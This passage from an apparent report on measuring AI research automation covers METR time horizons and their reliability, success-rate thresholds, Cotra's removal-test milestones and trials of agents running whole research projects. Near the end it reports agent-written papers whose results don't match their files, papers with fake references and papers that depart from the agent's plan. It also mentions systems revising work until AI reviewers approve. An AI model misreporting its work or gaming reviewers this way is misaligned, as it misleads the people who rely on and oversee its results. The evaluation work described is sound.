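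> chance of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−*s* × log₂(*h*/*t*)))

The curve is easier to follow in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. When *t* equals *h*, the odds are 1 to 1. Every halving of the task's length multiplies them by exp(*s*), which is about 1.8 for a slope of 0.6. The horizon at any other success rate *R* therefore depends on how many halvings it takes to reach the right odds:

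> horizon at *R* = *h*/2ˣ, where *x* = ln(*R*/(1 − *R*)) / *s*

Suppose a system has a 50 per cent horizon of 40 hours and a slope of 0.6. An 80 per cent success rate means odds of 4 to 1. The natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39, and dividing that by 0.6 gives 2.3 halvings, which shorten the task by a factor of about 5. The 80 per cent horizon is therefore about 8 hours.

| Success rate | Odds | Halvings | Horizon |
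|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 | 40 hours |
| 80% | 4 to 1 | 2.3 | 8 hours |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 3.7 | 3 hours 10 minutes |
| 95% | 19 to 1 | 4.9 | 80 minutes |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 7.7 | 12 minutes |

A slope of 0.6 is realistic. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports that METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50 per cent success and 25 minutes for 80 per cent, which imply a slope of about 0.56. But the horizons at high success rates are sensitive to the slope. The 95 per cent horizon in the table would be 40 minutes with a slope of 0.5 and about 3 hours with a slope of 0.8.

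METR estimated an 80 per cent horizon of 25 minutes for GPT-5, well below the 44 minutes predicted by assuming that a system has the same small chance of failing in every hour of work. Under that assumption, a system with a 50 per cent horizon of 40 hours would have an 80 per cent horizon of 13 hours. Evidently, systems fail some short tasks for reasons other than length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

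A 40-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people; agents are typically several times faster at the tasks they complete. A horizon of this length doesn't mean that the agent can replace an employee for a week, because METR compares its tasks to work for a new hire or a freelancer, who doesn't yet know the project and so takes longer than an experienced colleague. Each task also has to be a connected piece of work. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could do them at once.

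### The November 2026 update

By early 2026, METR's tests were too easy to measure the best models accurately. Most of the tasks behind its original time-horizon estimates took people 8 hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), and from May METR warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

METR published new measurements of public models on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new task suite includes more open-ended work and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), crediting The Information, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6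 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

The figures fit METR's earlier measurements, assuming that the working week is a 50 per cent horizon, the kind METR usually reports first. Going from GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes to 40 hours takes just over four doublings, or about 15 months at the new pace. The update came 15 months after METR added GPT-5 to its chart.

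Doubling every 3.6 months means growing about tenfold a year, compared with roughly threefold under METR's older estimate of a doubling every 7 months. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the suite that METR released in January, had already put recent growth at about tenfold a year. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful attempts) accounted for a large share of computing spending. The November figures show no slowdown so far.

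Growth has also outpaced an informed forecast. In January, when the best model had a 50 per cent horizon of about five hours, Cotra expected the longest horizon at the end of 2026 to be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40. Seven weeks later, after METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, she called her forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

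METR also tested work that software can't score. In one test, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers judged them. Press accounts of the result conflict. Newsroom America, summarising MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reach what METR calls "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago. Faisal writes that no model cleared the bar on judgement-heavy work.

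Newsroom America's two statements are compatible if the bar is a minimum standard and a useful evaluation has to exceed it, for instance by being good enough for METR to run. In that case, Faisal's version is slightly too harsh on Opus 5.5. The models had clearly improved in a year, but they still did not produce designs that specialists wanted. This matters for the full cycle because designing an evaluation means deciding what is worth measuring and how to measure it, which in AI research belongs to the Decide and Design stages.

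In another test, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Task length probably doesn't explain this, since an expert can presumably judge an argument in much less than a week. The difficulty is that a model gets no feedback during the task when its judgement is wrong.

Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. This seems right, because a handful of expert ratings can't support a curve like the one for software tasks. Planners therefore have a precise trend for work that software can score, but only a rough sense of direction for work that requires judgement.

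### How far to trust the numbers

METR's analysis treats the human time for each task as exact, although it may rest on a few people or on a guess. ErnestScribbler (2026), a LessWrong user, reran the analysis with that uncertainty included in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. The horizons themselves were less robust, with confidence intervals 14 per cent wider. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3, so a 40-hour horizon could be anything from 17 to 92 hours.

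METR also leaves out people who tried a task and failed when it estimates how long the task takes. Including them raised horizons by 28 to 47 per cent, because the times of successful experts understate the difficulty of tasks that other experts fail. This correction alone would raise a 40-hour horizon to between 51 and 59 hours.

METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled people, whose speed would make those tasks look shorter than they are. Horizons would then have grown faster than METR's trend shows. This possible bias remains untested because METR has not released the necessary data. A planner can still rely on the broad pace of growth, but shouldn't build a rule that depends on whether a horizon is 30 hours or 50.

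Another problem is that a logistic curve assumes each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) drops that assumption and reanalyses 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. It uses a spline (a flexible curve) and item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates question difficulty and test-taker ability together.

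Difficulty hardly changed between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but outside that range it rose almost as METR assumes. Extending a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If anything, this makes recent progress look more impressive, because the leading models passed the 30-minute mark some time ago.

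The flat stretch makes horizons less reliable at high success rates than at lower ones. The 99 per cent horizon of 12 minutes in the earlier table and GPT-5's 80 per cent horizon of 25 minutes both fall inside it. Since tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI, a slight change in ability could move such a horizon across most of that range. Claims about highly reliable systems should therefore rest on direct tests at the required success rate, not on a curve fitted mostly to tasks that systems often fail.

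The evidence is weakest for the longest tasks. Cotra notes that METR's older suite had far fewer very long tasks than short ones, and that the human completion times for the long tasks were more often guesses. The 95 per cent confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Once a model solves nearly everything in the suite, the data give a lower bound on its horizon but hardly constrain the upper bound. The new tasks should help, but their lengths are also estimates, so they may have the kind of systematic error that ErnestScribbler describes.

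Earlier results largely held up when METR (2026) introduced an enlarged task suite in January. METR re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, and the new figures generally fell within the old confidence intervals. This is evidence that the measure is reliable when new tasks are similar to the old ones, but not that it is reliable for different kinds of work.

METR found similar exponential trends in other domains, but the absolute horizons differed. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. Even if the range were only two orders of magnitude, a system with a 40-hour horizon in software could have a 24-minute horizon in another field, so a planner who cares about chemistry needs results from chemistry tasks.

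Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, doubts that any chart of this kind can show how fast AI is improving. The chart would need a scale on which each unit represents the same improvement, as each degree Celsius represents the same increase in temperature, and he argues that no measure of AI capability has this property. Fithian's flat stretch is an example. The objection weakens claims that use the bend in a line as evidence that progress is accelerating or slowing. It matters less for a functional threshold, which only requires evidence that a system can do a particular piece of work.

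### Whether a long horizon means a full cycle

There is a reasonable case that success on long tasks is evidence that a system could complete a research project. METR's typical long task is something like debugging a complex system, where every fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. An agent that can keep this up for the equivalent of a working week has to plan, remember and recover from its own mistakes. A research project requires the same abilities, which agents lacked until recently.

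But METR's standard tasks are self-contained and well specified, and software can check whether a system has succeeded. Like other benchmark tasks, they don't require the system to choose the problem or decide how to measure success. An automatic score also would not have exposed the leaked test questions in the three-month machine-learning project.

Feedback matters here at least as much as length. The table gives an example of each combination.

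| | Clear feedback during the work | Little feedback, or feedback that comes late |
|---|---|---|
| Short | Fixing a bug that a test exposes | Scoring a philosophical argument |
| Long | Rewriting the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean | Choosing and carrying out the three-month project |

AI systems are strongest in the left-hand column, even when the work is very long. Claude's agents needed 11 days for the Fermat proof, but they could use Lean to find out within minutes or hours whether a step was valid. Suppose a piece of work has 1,000 steps and the system gets each one right 99.9 per cent of the time. Without feedback, it finishes with no errors 37 per cent of the time. If feedback lets it find and fix nine errors in ten, that rises to 90 per cent. Feedback therefore lets the system do much longer work without getting better at any single step.

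For the items in the right-hand column, extra time may not help. A researcher who picks a dull question can work on it flawlessly for three months and learn of the mistake only when nobody uses the result, and an agent with a long time horizon would do the same thing faster.

METR has evidence of this gap in its own data. Agents did worse on messier tasks in the original paper, and in later work their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic scoring. Epoch AI's tests of its own staff's work, which require models to gather context as an employee would, provide similar evidence. When Epoch researcher Anson Ho first tried to automate his job, AI failed all the tasks, and Hong found that even the newest models still fall short of the standard for employees.

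The size of the gap is disputed. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark horizons with data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in their own research work. At 80 per cent success, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. However, other people inferred the benchmark horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. METR had not measured them, so part of the difference could come from the inference.

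*"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress* (Todd, 2026) argues that people confuse AI being worse at something with AI improving slowly at it. Todd thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on work that is hard to check, partly because skills learned on checkable tasks carry over. His examples include LMCA, a benchmark of over a thousand conceptual arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety. He concedes that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average, though probably still fast. Research taste and conceptual reasoning are close to what METR's judgement tests measure.

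Naam and Todd could both be right about the present. A ratio of 33 is about five doublings, which at 3.6 months per doubling is a lag of 18 months, close to Todd's estimate. They disagree about whether the lag is stable. Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts, which would widen the gap every month. Four months of data from one company can't settle this. The improvement in designing evaluations favours Todd, but METR's grades are too coarse to show whether judgement is keeping pace with coding.

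Even if all work had clear feedback, a system with a 40-hour horizon would fall far short of the three-month project. The project took nine researcher-months, or about 1,440 hours of labour, but only about 480 working hours passed because three people worked in parallel. It isn't obvious which figure to use as the project's length, and METR's rule about work that people can split suggests something in between. With a slope of 0.6, the formula gives such a system a success rate of 10 per cent at 480 hours and 4 per cent at 1,440. To succeed 80 per cent of the time, a system would need a 50 per cent horizon of between 2,400 and 7,100 hours. These figures extend the curve well beyond the tasks METR has tested, so they are only rough estimates of the gap.

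A short horizon in a domain is therefore stronger evidence that a system can't complete a full cycle than a long horizon is that it can. If a system can't debug code for an afternoon, it probably won't complete a machine-learning study unless its scaffold can divide the study into very small pieces. But one that can debug for a week may be able to do most of the Build and Run stages and still need a person to tell it what to build.

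### Choosing a success rate

METR reports time horizons at success rates of 50 and 80 per cent, but neither rate is special for users. The rate a user needs depends on how serious failures are, which depends on who notices them. Karpathy's autoresearch loop was useful at a success rate of about 3 per cent because its failures did little harm and were easy to detect, whereas a system that designed bridges would be worthless at that rate.

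The minimum worthwhile rate follows from comparing benefits and costs. Suppose a good result is worth *V*, each attempt costs *K*, and checking it costs *C*. Checking misses a share *m* of the failures, and every missed failure causes a loss *L*. The system is worth using if *RV* is greater than *K* + *C* + (1 − *R*)*mL*, which means that:

> minimum *R* = (*K* + *C* + *mL*) / (*V* + *mL*)

The table applies this to the three-month project, with *V* at $225,000 (the cost of the human team) and *K* at $90,000. The loss figures are invented.

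| How failures come to light | Checking, per attempt | Loss from a missed failure | Minimum success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| They are obvious at once | $0 | None missed | 40% |
| A month of expert checking finds all of them | $25,000 | None missed | 51% |
| The same checking finds half | $25,000 | $500,000 | 77% |
| Nobody checks | $0 | $2 million | 94% |

The system and the project are the same in every row, yet the required success rate more than doubles. A single rate therefore can't serve for all domains, and an 80 per cent horizon may be stricter than one user needs but far too risky for another. The formula assumes that checking never rejects good work and that the human team is perfectly reliable. The second assumption favours the human team, so a fair comparison would also subtract the cost of the team's undetected failures.

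A system that reports its failures can be worth more than one that succeeds more often. Suppose system A produces a sound result on 60 per cent of projects and reports failure on the rest, while system B produces a sound result on 80 per cent and a convincing but wrong one on the other 20. If no one else checks the results and each wrong one costs the user $500,000, A gains the user an average of $45,000 per project and B loses $10,000. A threshold should therefore state both how often the system delivers a good result, which METR's horizons cover, and how often it presents a bad result as good, which they do not.

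For some strategic work, a very low success rate is enough. A government that wants to break a rival's encryption can test whether an attack works, and it needs only one that does. If each attempt cost $100,000, about what Claude's attack on HAWK cost, a working attack would cost $10 million on average at a 1 per cent success rate, which many states could afford. A system would reach an 80 per cent threshold in cryptography far too late for anyone defending against such attacks.

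That calculation assumes that repeated attempts are worth making, and GPT-5's results show why this may be wrong. If a system always succeeds at a third of tasks, always fails at another third, and succeeds half the time on the rest, its overall success rate is 50 per cent. Three tries would raise that to 88 per cent if attempts were independent, but here they raise it to only 63 per cent, because retrying doesn't help with the tasks the system always fails. A user who stops after the first success or the third failure pays for about 3.1 attempts per finished task, compared with two for a user who tries each task once. Evaluators should therefore publish results for each task as well as the average, so that users can tell an unreliable system from one that is reliable at some tasks and incapable of others.

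High success rates are also expensive to establish. METR doesn't report a 99 per cent horizon, partly because measuring it would take many more tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result. Even if a system never fails, it takes 14 projects to show with 95 per cent confidence that its true success rate is above 80 per cent, 59 to show that it is above 95 per cent, and 299 to show that it is above 99 per cent. At $90,000 per attempt, those tests would cost about $1.3 million, $5.3 million and $27 million, excluding the cost of having experts grade the results.

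For AI research, a 50 per cent success rate is a sensible threshold for a warning. A laboratory has experts who can discard bad results, and at that rate a system would be slightly cheaper than the human team in the example, as long as failures were easy to spot. A claim that the system can replace the team should meet a higher standard, such as 80 per cent, with a limit of perhaps 5 per cent on bad results that it presents as sound. That limit should be much stricter when people will act on the result without checking it, as with a safety test for a new model, even if the system then reports more often that it could not reach an answer.

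## Degrees of automation

A system that reliably completes projects could still be working in a sector that would collapse without people. Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, measures this dependence by asking how far a sector's output would fall if every person were removed and the machines were left. In every major sector, the answer has always been 100 per cent. Cotra defines three milestones between that point and a sector that would do better without people.

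### The removal test

Let Y(H, A) be a sector's output with its people, H, and its AI systems, A. Then Y(H, 0) is what the people would produce alone, and Y(0, A) is what the AI systems would.

| Milestone | Meaning | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | AI systems alone can produce some output | Y(0, A) > 0 |
| Parity | Losing the AI systems would cut output more than losing the people | Y(0, A) > Y(H, 0) |
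| 25 per cent criterion | Losing the people would cut output by less than a quarter | Y(0, A) > 0.75 × Y(H, A) |
| Supremacy | Losing the people would raise output | Y(0, A) > Y(H, A) |

The 25 per cent criterion comes from Cotra's January 2026 definition of fully automated AI research, where H is the leading company's technical staff and Y is its rate of technical progress on relevant benchmarks.

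Suppose a sector produces 100 units with both people and AI, and 40 with people alone. Which milestones the sector has reached depends on how much the AI systems could produce alone.

| Output of AI alone | Change in output if the people leave | Adequacy | Parity | 25 per cent criterion | Supremacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −100% | No | No | No | No |
| 5 | −95% | Yes | No | No | No |
| 45 | −55% | Yes | Yes | No | No |
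| 80 | −20% | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 105 | +5% | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Removing the AI systems would cut output by 60 per cent in every row. This loss and the loss from removing the people don't have to add up to 100 per cent. When AI alone produces 5, they add up to 155 per cent, because people and AI systems make each other more productive.

Parity depends on how much people could produce without AI. If they could produce only 4 units instead of 40, AI systems that could produce 5 without people would already have reached parity, even though losing the people would still cut output by 95 per cent, from 100 units to 5. A sector that relies heavily on AI can therefore reach parity early, so parity doesn't mean that people are nearly unnecessary.

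The 25 per cent criterion is stricter than parity whenever AI speeds up a sector by more than a third. At a third, people alone would produce 75 of every 100 units they produce with AI, and the two criteria are the same. If AI has doubled the pace of research, as it may nearly have done at Anthropic, people alone would produce 50. AI systems alone would then need to produce more than 50 units to reach parity and more than 75 to meet the 25 per cent criterion.

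Forecasters expect AI research to move quickly from parity to stricter milestones. In August, Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026) put parity and the 25 per cent criterion at similar times. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a post on software engineering (SWE) by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives a 30 per cent chance of parity in AI research by the end of 2028. It gives a 26 per cent chance of a much stricter milestone, at which firing all the people would slow research by only about 5 per cent. Adequacy could come years before either, so the choice between adequacy and parity affects a forecast much more than the choice between a 25 and a 5 per cent cut-off.

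The test must also specify what is removed and how much time is allowed for adjustment. Redwood Research compares losing the people, meaning everyone who can program or has done machine-learning research, with going back to the AI of 2020, which leaves researchers their ordinary software. Engineers who have relied on agents for a year might do badly in their first month without them and much better after six months, so Y(H, 0) would depend on when someone measured it.

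### Farming and chess

A machine can be indispensable without being autonomous. Cotra estimates that farm yields would probably fall by well over 90 per cent if farmers gave up their machines and worked like medieval peasants. But without people to operate the machines, yields would fall to zero, so farming hasn't reached adequacy. Similarly, an AI company could truthfully report that its research would collapse without AI, and still have no system that could do research alone.

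A high percentage of automated work can be equally misleading. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) simulates 40 possible paths for AI research and development, most of which reach 99 per cent automation by the early to mid-2030s. In the model, if AI has automated a fraction *f* of the work, *L* units of human labour count as *L*/(1 − *f*). At 99 per cent automation, 1,000 researchers count as 100,000. But with no researchers, *L* is zero, and so is effective labour for any *f* below 100 per cent. A sector could therefore be 99 per cent automated by this measure and still be unable to work without people.

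Chess is at the other end of the scale. A person working with a chess program can draw against another program by accepting every move their own program suggests. However, the person adds only cost, so anyone who wanted the most wins per dollar would use the program alone.

This example also shows that supremacy depends on counting the wages and delays that come with keeping people. If people cost nothing and could always step aside, keeping them could never reduce output, and no sector would reach supremacy. In the last row of the table, the extra 5 units might come from spending the saved wages on more computing, or from no longer waiting for someone to approve each experiment. A claim of supremacy should therefore compare output with and without people at the same total budget.

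### Cotra's dates

Cotra applies the three milestones to AI research and to AI production, the physical industries that make and power AI systems. The parity dates below are her medians, as Redwood Research reports them. The other entries follow the order and spacing she described in April 2026.

| Milestone | AI research | AI production |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | By about 2028, and possibly already reached | After supremacy in AI research |
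| Parity | Early 2030 | Mid-2032 |
| Supremacy | Within a year of parity | After parity in AI production |

In April, Cotra thought that AI research had probably not reached adequacy. If teams of agents replaced all the researchers, she expected them to get badly stuck and stop making progress within weeks. She wasn't sure, because agents could already run for a long time, give instructions to other agents and leave notes for them. Tens of thousands of them might produce terrible code and still advance the field slightly over several years.

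She allows only a year between parity and supremacy in AI research because progress would be much faster by then. She thinks automating AI production after that would mainly mean deploying the resulting systems widely and building enough robots and other equipment.

The production dates are the most doubtful. In Cotra and Lee's debate, Lee imagines that everyone who works in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving behind the machines and textbooks. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because much of the knowledge exists only in workers' heads. If he is right, general intelligence wouldn't be enough to pass the removal test quickly in chip-making, since even billions of intelligent people would fail it at first.

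Cotra replies that companies have a financial reason to train AI systems on those workers' tasks before anyone disappears, and that more capable systems could work out the rest by reading and experimenting. Both replies seem plausible for the factories themselves, where the money is concentrated, but less so for the thousands of obscure suppliers behind them. Robots are also at an early stage. Epoch AI's *how fast could robot production scale up* notes that customers buy most of today's humanoid robots for research or marketing, so the recent growth in sales is weak evidence about how fast useful robots will spread.

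Other forecasters give a wide range of dates. Redwood Research's median is early 2031 for research parity and late 2034 for a version of production parity that also covers everything needed to win wars. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that the AI researcher Ege Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. The AI Futures Project expects something close to research parity in 2027.

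Cotra may now favor earlier dates than those she gave in April. In November, she called METR's report on Anthropic the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years and wrote that it pointed to much shorter timelines than most outside researchers had projected.

The gap between the median dates for two milestones can overstate how long planners would have between them. Cotra's parity dates are about two and a half years apart, but the median wait between them is probably shorter. Each step has a small chance of taking a very long time, and these chances accumulate, pushing back the median for the later milestone. Redwood Research's medians for research parity and for AI that dominates top experts are about 3.5 years apart, but its median estimate of the wait between them is only about 1.75 years, assuming that parity arrives before 2035.

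### How other milestones compare

*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario from the AI Futures Project, sets out a series of milestones in AI capability. An early one is the "superhuman coder", which does the coding work of AI research as well as the best human engineer, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies. This milestone doesn't require adequacy. In the three-month machine-learning project, a superhuman coder could write all four filters in an afternoon and still need someone to decide what to test next.

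The "superhuman AI researcher" of Lifland and colleagues is much closer to Cotra's parity, but it compares AI systems with the world's best human researchers working without AI, while parity compares them with a company's own staff. If the world's best researchers could produce 50 units without AI and the company's staff could produce 40, AI systems that produced 45 alone would reach parity but would not count as superhuman researchers.

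"Top-expert-dominating AI", the highest level in this part of the ladder, beats the best human experts at virtually all tasks. The term describes performance on tasks rather than a sector's output, so it has no exact equivalent in the removal test. Such a system would almost certainly bring AI research past parity. But if people were still better at one essential task, removing them could reduce output, which would leave the sector short of supremacy.

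Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish AGI from "recursive AI", which can carry out the whole cycle of AI research and development and create markedly more advanced systems without human input. This standard is stricter than adequacy, because agents that barely make progress might never produce a markedly better system. It can be looser than parity, because it sets no deadline. Agents working at 5 units out of 100 would need 20 years to make a year's normal progress, and might still qualify as recursive AI. A trigger based on the term should therefore include a time limit.

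### Why adequacy could pass unnoticed

No AI company will dismiss all its researchers to test whether AI systems can continue the research without them. Cotra points out that a company has especially little reason to do so when the systems are only just adequate, since this would ruin the company's output. Adequacy still matters for any plan that assumes AI development stops when people stop working on it.

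The first signs would also be hard to measure. If agents worked at 5 per cent of the normal pace, a three-month trial would produce about four and a half days' worth of normal progress, which random variation in benchmark scores could easily hide. A short trial could also overstate what agents can do, because they might do well for several weeks by finishing experiments that people had planned, then run out of good ideas. The removal test should therefore measure the rate of output that AI systems can sustain, and a trial has to last long enough for them to use up the work people had planned.

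Cotra ran into a small version of this problem when she checked her predictions for 2026. One was that AI agents would probably be able to organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests by the end of the year. In August she couldn't tell whether they already could. They seemed to have every necessary ability, but setting them up might have taken more trouble and money than anyone would spend on a child's party.

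She was much more confident that agents couldn't organise a wedding for 100 guests, because people would pay for that and she would have heard if agents could do it. A lack of known successes is good evidence that agents can't do a task only when someone has a strong reason to try it. Barely adequate AI research is more like the birthday party, because people have less reason to try it and the lack of known successes is therefore weaker evidence.

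### Partial substitutes for the experiment

A company could run the removal test on a walled-off project instead of the whole organisation. Three teams would work for six months with the same code and computing budget: researchers with agents, researchers with the AI of 2020, and agents alone. Comparing their progress would give rough estimates of Y(H, A), Y(H, 0) and Y(0, A). The experiment would test parity much better than adequacy, because agents working at 45 per cent of the normal pace would make about 80 days' progress in six months, which is easier to detect than the nine days' progress they would make at 5 per cent.

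People outside the wall would still repair the servers, buy the chips and write papers that the agents could read. A small project also leaves out the largest training runs, where one poor decision can waste months of a company's computing. Good results would therefore show that agents can advance a project inside a working human organisation, but the agents could still fail without one.

Safety is another difficulty because few companies would let agents work unmonitored for six months. They could allow human monitors to stop the project but not to advise the agents. The agents might still learn something from each stop and restart, but counting the first stop as the end of the trial would prevent this.

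Redwood Research's early-2026 runs came fairly close to such a project. The agents received one or two hours' worth of written guidance, then worked with occasional reminders. On two software projects that would take people between 3 and 30 years of labour, they appeared to do 3 to 12 months of useful work. On a hard AI research task, they made as much progress as a strong professional would make in a few days to slightly more than a week.

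The agents did worse on the research task mainly because they were poor at finding ideas, choosing between them and deciding how long to spend on each. They spent most of their time on small adjustments. Newer models are better, but in a sector without people these weaknesses would matter more than any others, because nobody else would supply the ideas. The reminders also mattered, because the agents tended to treat the software as finished before trying the harder improvements.

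A company could also remove people gradually, halving a project's staff, then halving it again, and recording output each time. This is cheap and helps estimate how many people a sector needs, which may matter more to policy than whether it needs any. Cotra suggests a similar milestone for AI production, in which AI systems direct a thousand unskilled people through cameras and earpieces. Lee thinks tens of millions of people would be necessary.

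It is risky to extrapolate from partial staff cuts to removing everyone. Even if removing 90 per cent of researchers reduced output by only 10 per cent, removing the rest could reduce it to nothing, because they might be choosing every research question.

### From one cycle to a whole sector

A completed cycle is the basic unit of sustaining a sector, but the success rate R is only one factor in how much the sector would produce. Suppose AI research consisted of projects like the three-month one, and people and AI together completed 100 every quarter, while people alone completed 40. A system with a 50 per cent success rate would complete 5 projects with enough computing power for 10 attempts, and 45 with enough for 90. The same system could therefore be barely adequate or past parity, depending on how many copies the sector could run.

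This calculation treats each project as separate, but research builds on earlier research. Suppose 5 per cent of completed projects contain an error that nobody notices, which might be acceptable for a single project. If a new project relies on ten earlier results, the chance that at least one is wrong is about 40 per cent (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Human researchers eventually find many such errors when something doesn't work as expected. In a sector without people, AI systems would have to find the errors themselves, including those they all tend to make.

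Sustaining a sector may also require little more than completing ordinary tasks. Cotra observes that people can rarely divide an hour of debugging between colleagues, but nearly always divide a project that takes several years of labour. Large projects may consist mostly of tasks that take a few weeks. If so, agents that consistently completed 80-hour tasks could keep a project of any size going, with some dividing up the work and others doing it.

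Cotra doubts that dividing a large project into written tasks for AI agents would fully work, because people on such a project benefit from understanding how the whole fits together, and task lists capture only part of that. She estimates that dividing a six-month project precisely enough for workers without this understanding might take two months. But agents cost little to run and don't tire of tedious work, so they can keep far more detailed records than people do. The approach may succeed first in software, where the parts of a project have clear boundaries.

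AI research has fewer clear boundaries, since one surprising result can change which projects are worth doing. When the three researchers found that their best filter had benefited from leaked test questions, the discovery mattered to every other team using the same text. A system that completed its own project but told nobody about the leak would leave the other teams to repeat the mistake. To sustain the field, AI systems would also have to pass on such warnings, abandon projects that had become pointless and move computing power to better ones, none of which is required by a test of a single cycle.

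## Tests that give AI systems a whole research project

Since 2025, several teams have had AI agents carry out research projects and write them up as papers. These are the closest existing tests of a full cycle in AI research. Some tests give the agents only a field or a theme, so the agents must find their own question, as the strict criterion for autonomy requires. Others also give them the question, which makes it easier to compare their answer with what people achieved.

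### Papers that passed review

The best-known success belongs to The AI Scientist, a system built by the company Sakana AI and university researchers. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system generates research ideas, discards those too close to published work, writes code, runs experiments and drafts a paper. Its developers gave it the theme of a workshop at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference, and submitted three of its papers in 2025 with the organisers' permission. The reviewers knew that some submissions came from AI, but not which ones.

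One of the three papers, which reported a negative result, received scores of 6, 7 and 6, where 6 means "weak accept". The organisers said they would very likely have accepted it if the team had not decided in advance to withdraw any AI-written paper. The other two did not meet the standard for acceptance.

The workshop accepted 70 per cent of submissions, so three typical human papers would have produced about two acceptances. The main conference accepted 32 per cent, and the team judged none of its three papers good enough for it. People had also picked the most promising outputs at each stage, checking that the idea suited the workshop, that the code implemented it and that the formatting was correct. Yamada and colleagues point out that without this filtering the system would still have produced the same three papers, along with others, at a greater total cost. Under the strict criterion,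 however, choosing between outputs counts as help.

ScientistTwo, from Google Cloud AI Research, has a much higher reported success rate. Nam, Yoon and colleagues (*ScientistTwo*, 2026) gave it 107 problems from papers accepted at top conferences. For each problem, the system lists the limitations of the best human method, generates ideas to overcome them and ranks the ideas by novelty. It tests the leading ideas on part of the benchmark, then the promising ones on all of it. Next, it removes parts of the best method to see which matter. Finally, it drafts a paper and runs further experiments in response to a simulated peer reviewer. If no idea works after a set number of rounds, the system stops.

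ScientistTwo improved on the human method for 86 of the 107 problems, with an average relative gain of 25.2 per cent. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an AI system that grades manuscripts, also scored ScientistTwo's papers higher than the average accepted paper at two top conferences.

The gains are evidence that AI can improve published methods without help. But a published paper supplies a question worth asking, a benchmark and a strong method to build on, so people had done most of the Decide stage. ScientistTwo also tunes its ideas on the same benchmark that measures the final gain, so luck may account for part of the 25.2 per cent. The review scores are even weaker evidence, because the system revises each paper until its own AI reviewers approve, and a paper that satisfies one AI reviewer may well satisfy another even if the research is poor.

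### What AI reviewers miss

The Stanford reviewer does badly at telling good papers from bad ones. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 200 human-written papers submitted to ICLR 2025, half of which the conference had accepted. Human reviewers had scored the accepted papers 1.52 points higher on average than the rejected ones, but the AI reviewer's average scores for the two groups differed by only 0.25. The team judged from the text of its reviews that it favoured accepting 52 per cent of the rejected papers.

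The team then used it on papers from ResearchArena, their own test of whole research projects. Three general-purpose agents each received 13 fields of computer science, such as compiler optimisation or computer vision, and a short guide to good research practice. Three times in each field, each agent had to choose a question, run experiments and write a paper. This produced 117 papers at about $9 each. Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, averaged 5.45 from the Stanford reviewer, slightly above the 5.42 of a typical human submission.

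Scores fell by 0.4 to 0.9 points when other AI reviewers could inspect the code and logs as well as the paper. Zhang and colleagues themselves also checked every paper against its files. The table gives the share of each agent's 39 papers that had each problem.

| Problem | Codex (GPT-5.4) | Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | Kimi Code (K2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported results or methods don't match the files | 5% | 31% | 77% |
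| Fake or incorrect references | 8% | 36% | 72% |
| Experiments too limited for the claims or the topic | 41% | 26% | 82% |
| Work departs from the agent's own plan | 21% | 18% | 33% |

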